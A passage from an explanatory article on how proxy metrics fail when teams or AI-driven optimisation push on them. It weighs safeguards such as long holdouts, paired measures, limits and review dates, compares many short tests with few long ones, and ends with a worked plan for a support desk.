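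His simulations also show why a larger test doesn't make up for a poor proxy. Unless the proxy and the north star were perfectly aligned, a rule based only on the proxy approved changes that had no effect on the north star more often as the test grew. This is because a larger test is better at detecting a real rise in clicks, even when that rise brings no extra plays.

### When a good proxy stops being good

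A proxy can pass all these tests and then fail because a team optimises for it. One workshop participant described teams that find a link between engagement at seven days and at 60 days, and then send users a notification every seven days.

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 new users come back on day 7. Half of those are still active on day 60, as are a tenth of the other 700, which makes 220 in all. The team's notification raises the number who come back on day 7 to 500. At the old rates, 300 users should now be active on day 60, but the number will still be 220 if the extra 200 only open the app to clear the notification.

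The original finding was correct. People used to come back on day 7 because they liked the app, and that was also why they stayed. The notification gave them another reason to come back, which broke the link between returning and staying through the causal mechanism Manheim and Garrabrant describe. A proxy is therefore validated only for particular ways of raising it, and a team that finds a new way has to validate the proxy again. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind as those used to build it, and that it can go out of date as those experiments change.

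Optimisation by AI makes this problem harder to avoid, because software that tries thousands of variants will probably find some that work in ways no earlier experiment tried. It also tends to pick variants with unusually large effects on the proxy. Few past long experiments include such variants, because teams usually end those tests early. A company should therefore measure the goal for the variants that the search picks, not just for typical ones.

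### Safeguards and what they cost

A long holdout is the most reliable safeguard because it needs no assumption about how short-run measures relate to the goal, but it is expensive if the change is good. For example, a company might have 100,000 customers, 80% of whom renew each year, and be testing a change worth $2 a month per customer.

| Customers held out for a year | Cost if the change is good | Margin of error on the change in renewals |
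|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $24,000 | ±2.5 points |
| 5,000 | $120,000 | ±1.1 points |
| 20,000 | $480,000 | ±0.6 points |

If the change turns out to be harmful, the holdout saves money instead. Either way, the company has to keep the old version running, which takes engineers' time. If it keeps updating the new version, the comparison after a year measures the combined effect of all the updates. A board needs that result to decide whether to keep an AI system, but developers can't tell from it which update caused any harm.

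A less expensive test is to pair the proxy with a measure of whatever people or software could most easily sacrifice to raise it. In the Swedish screening trial, that measure was the count of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings. Someone outside the team should collect the paired measure, and the system shouldn't be trained on it, because it would then become a second target with its own weaknesses. The measure can only reveal sacrifices that somebody thought of.

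Another option is to set a limit for the proxy instead of optimising it. A company could require an average handling time of under 10 minutes, give no credit for going lower, and choose among the qualifying versions by how many problems they solve. This approach gives up any real gains beyond the limit. Limits also distort behaviour near the threshold, as England's four-hour emergency care target did when hospitals admitted extra patients just before the deadline.

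Stopping early keeps the gains from mild optimisation and avoids some of the harm from going further. The stopping rule that Karwowski and colleagues tested was safe but gave up part of the true reward. A company that can measure the goal for a small sample at each stage may do better by continuing while that measure rises and stopping when it levels off, though it has to pay for the samples.

Setting a review date takes the least effort. The company decides in advance when a proxy will lapse unless someone shows that it still works. The review takes some staff time, and letting a proxy lapse can interrupt a useful series of figures. Reviews achieve nothing if managers renew every proxy automatically, so the reviewer shouldn't be someone whose results depend on the proxy.

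### Many short tests or a few long ones

Long tests also take up time and users that a company could use to test other ideas, so Zhang and colleagues favour many two-week tests over fewer two-month ones.

Suppose a company could run 100 two-month tests and find 10 real gains. In the same time, it could run up to 400 two-week tests. If the extra ideas are as good as the first hundred, 40 of the 400 will be real gains, and the company will find 65% of them, or 26. At the precision Netflix observed, it will also launch about 7 changes with no confirmed benefit. The long tests would produce more total benefit only if those 7 changes did, on average, more than twice as much harm as a typical gain does good. Netflix found no significant harm from such changes within two months.

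The argument depends on the company having enough ideas to test, and on the gains from different changes adding together. If it has only 100 ideas worth testing, the short tests find 6.5 gains, compared with 10 for the long ones. But even if the extra 300 ideas were only a fifth as likely to work as the first 100, the short tests would find slightly more gains than the long ones, although a larger share of launches would then be useless.

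Chou's work supports the same conclusion when the proxy is good. He finds that a company with a good proxy should run more and smaller experiments, and one with a poor proxy should run fewer and larger ones. Both analyses come from Netflix, and neither covers harm that takes a year to appear. The possibility of such harm is a reason to run a few much longer experiments alongside the short ones, but not to prefer two-month tests to two-week tests, since both would miss it. A company that holds out 5% of its users for a year still has the other 95% for short tests. Sigerson and colleagues consider even a few long experiments immensely valuable, because without any, a company can't know whether its short ones are reliable.

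### A plan for the support desk

The support desk's managers could settle the following points before the developers train anything to reduce handling time.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Goal | Problems solved per hour of work, with customers as the judges |
| Horizon | 30 days for solved problems, one year for renewals |
| Proxy | Handling time, compared only between tickets of the same type |
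| Paired measure | Solution rate, from calls to a random sample of customers |
| Limit | No credit for an average below 8 minutes |
| Holdout | 5% of customers stay with the old desk for a year |
| Review | Every three months, and whenever the system starts saving time in a new way |
| Result that ends the use of handling time | A solution rate below 53.3% in the sample, or renewals clearly below the holdout's |

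The managers shouldn't rely on repeat tickets for the paired measure, because repeat tickets also fall when customers give up. The sample of customers called has to include people who never wrote back. Callers should ask the holdout customers the same questions, in case the people who answer the phone are unusually satisfied or annoyed.

The faster desk breaks even at a solution rate of 53.3%, which the managers would have to recalculate if the system's speed changed. Measuring the solution rate accurately enough takes about 900 calls. At five minutes each, that is 75 hours of work, or $2,250 at the desk's usual $30 an hour. If the true rate were 50%, the rate measured over 900 calls would be below the break-even point about 98% of the time.

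The managers would then stop using handling time to train the system or choose between versions, though they could still use it to plan shifts. They would know to do this about a month after the first tickets, 11 months before the holdout could provide a full year of renewal data.
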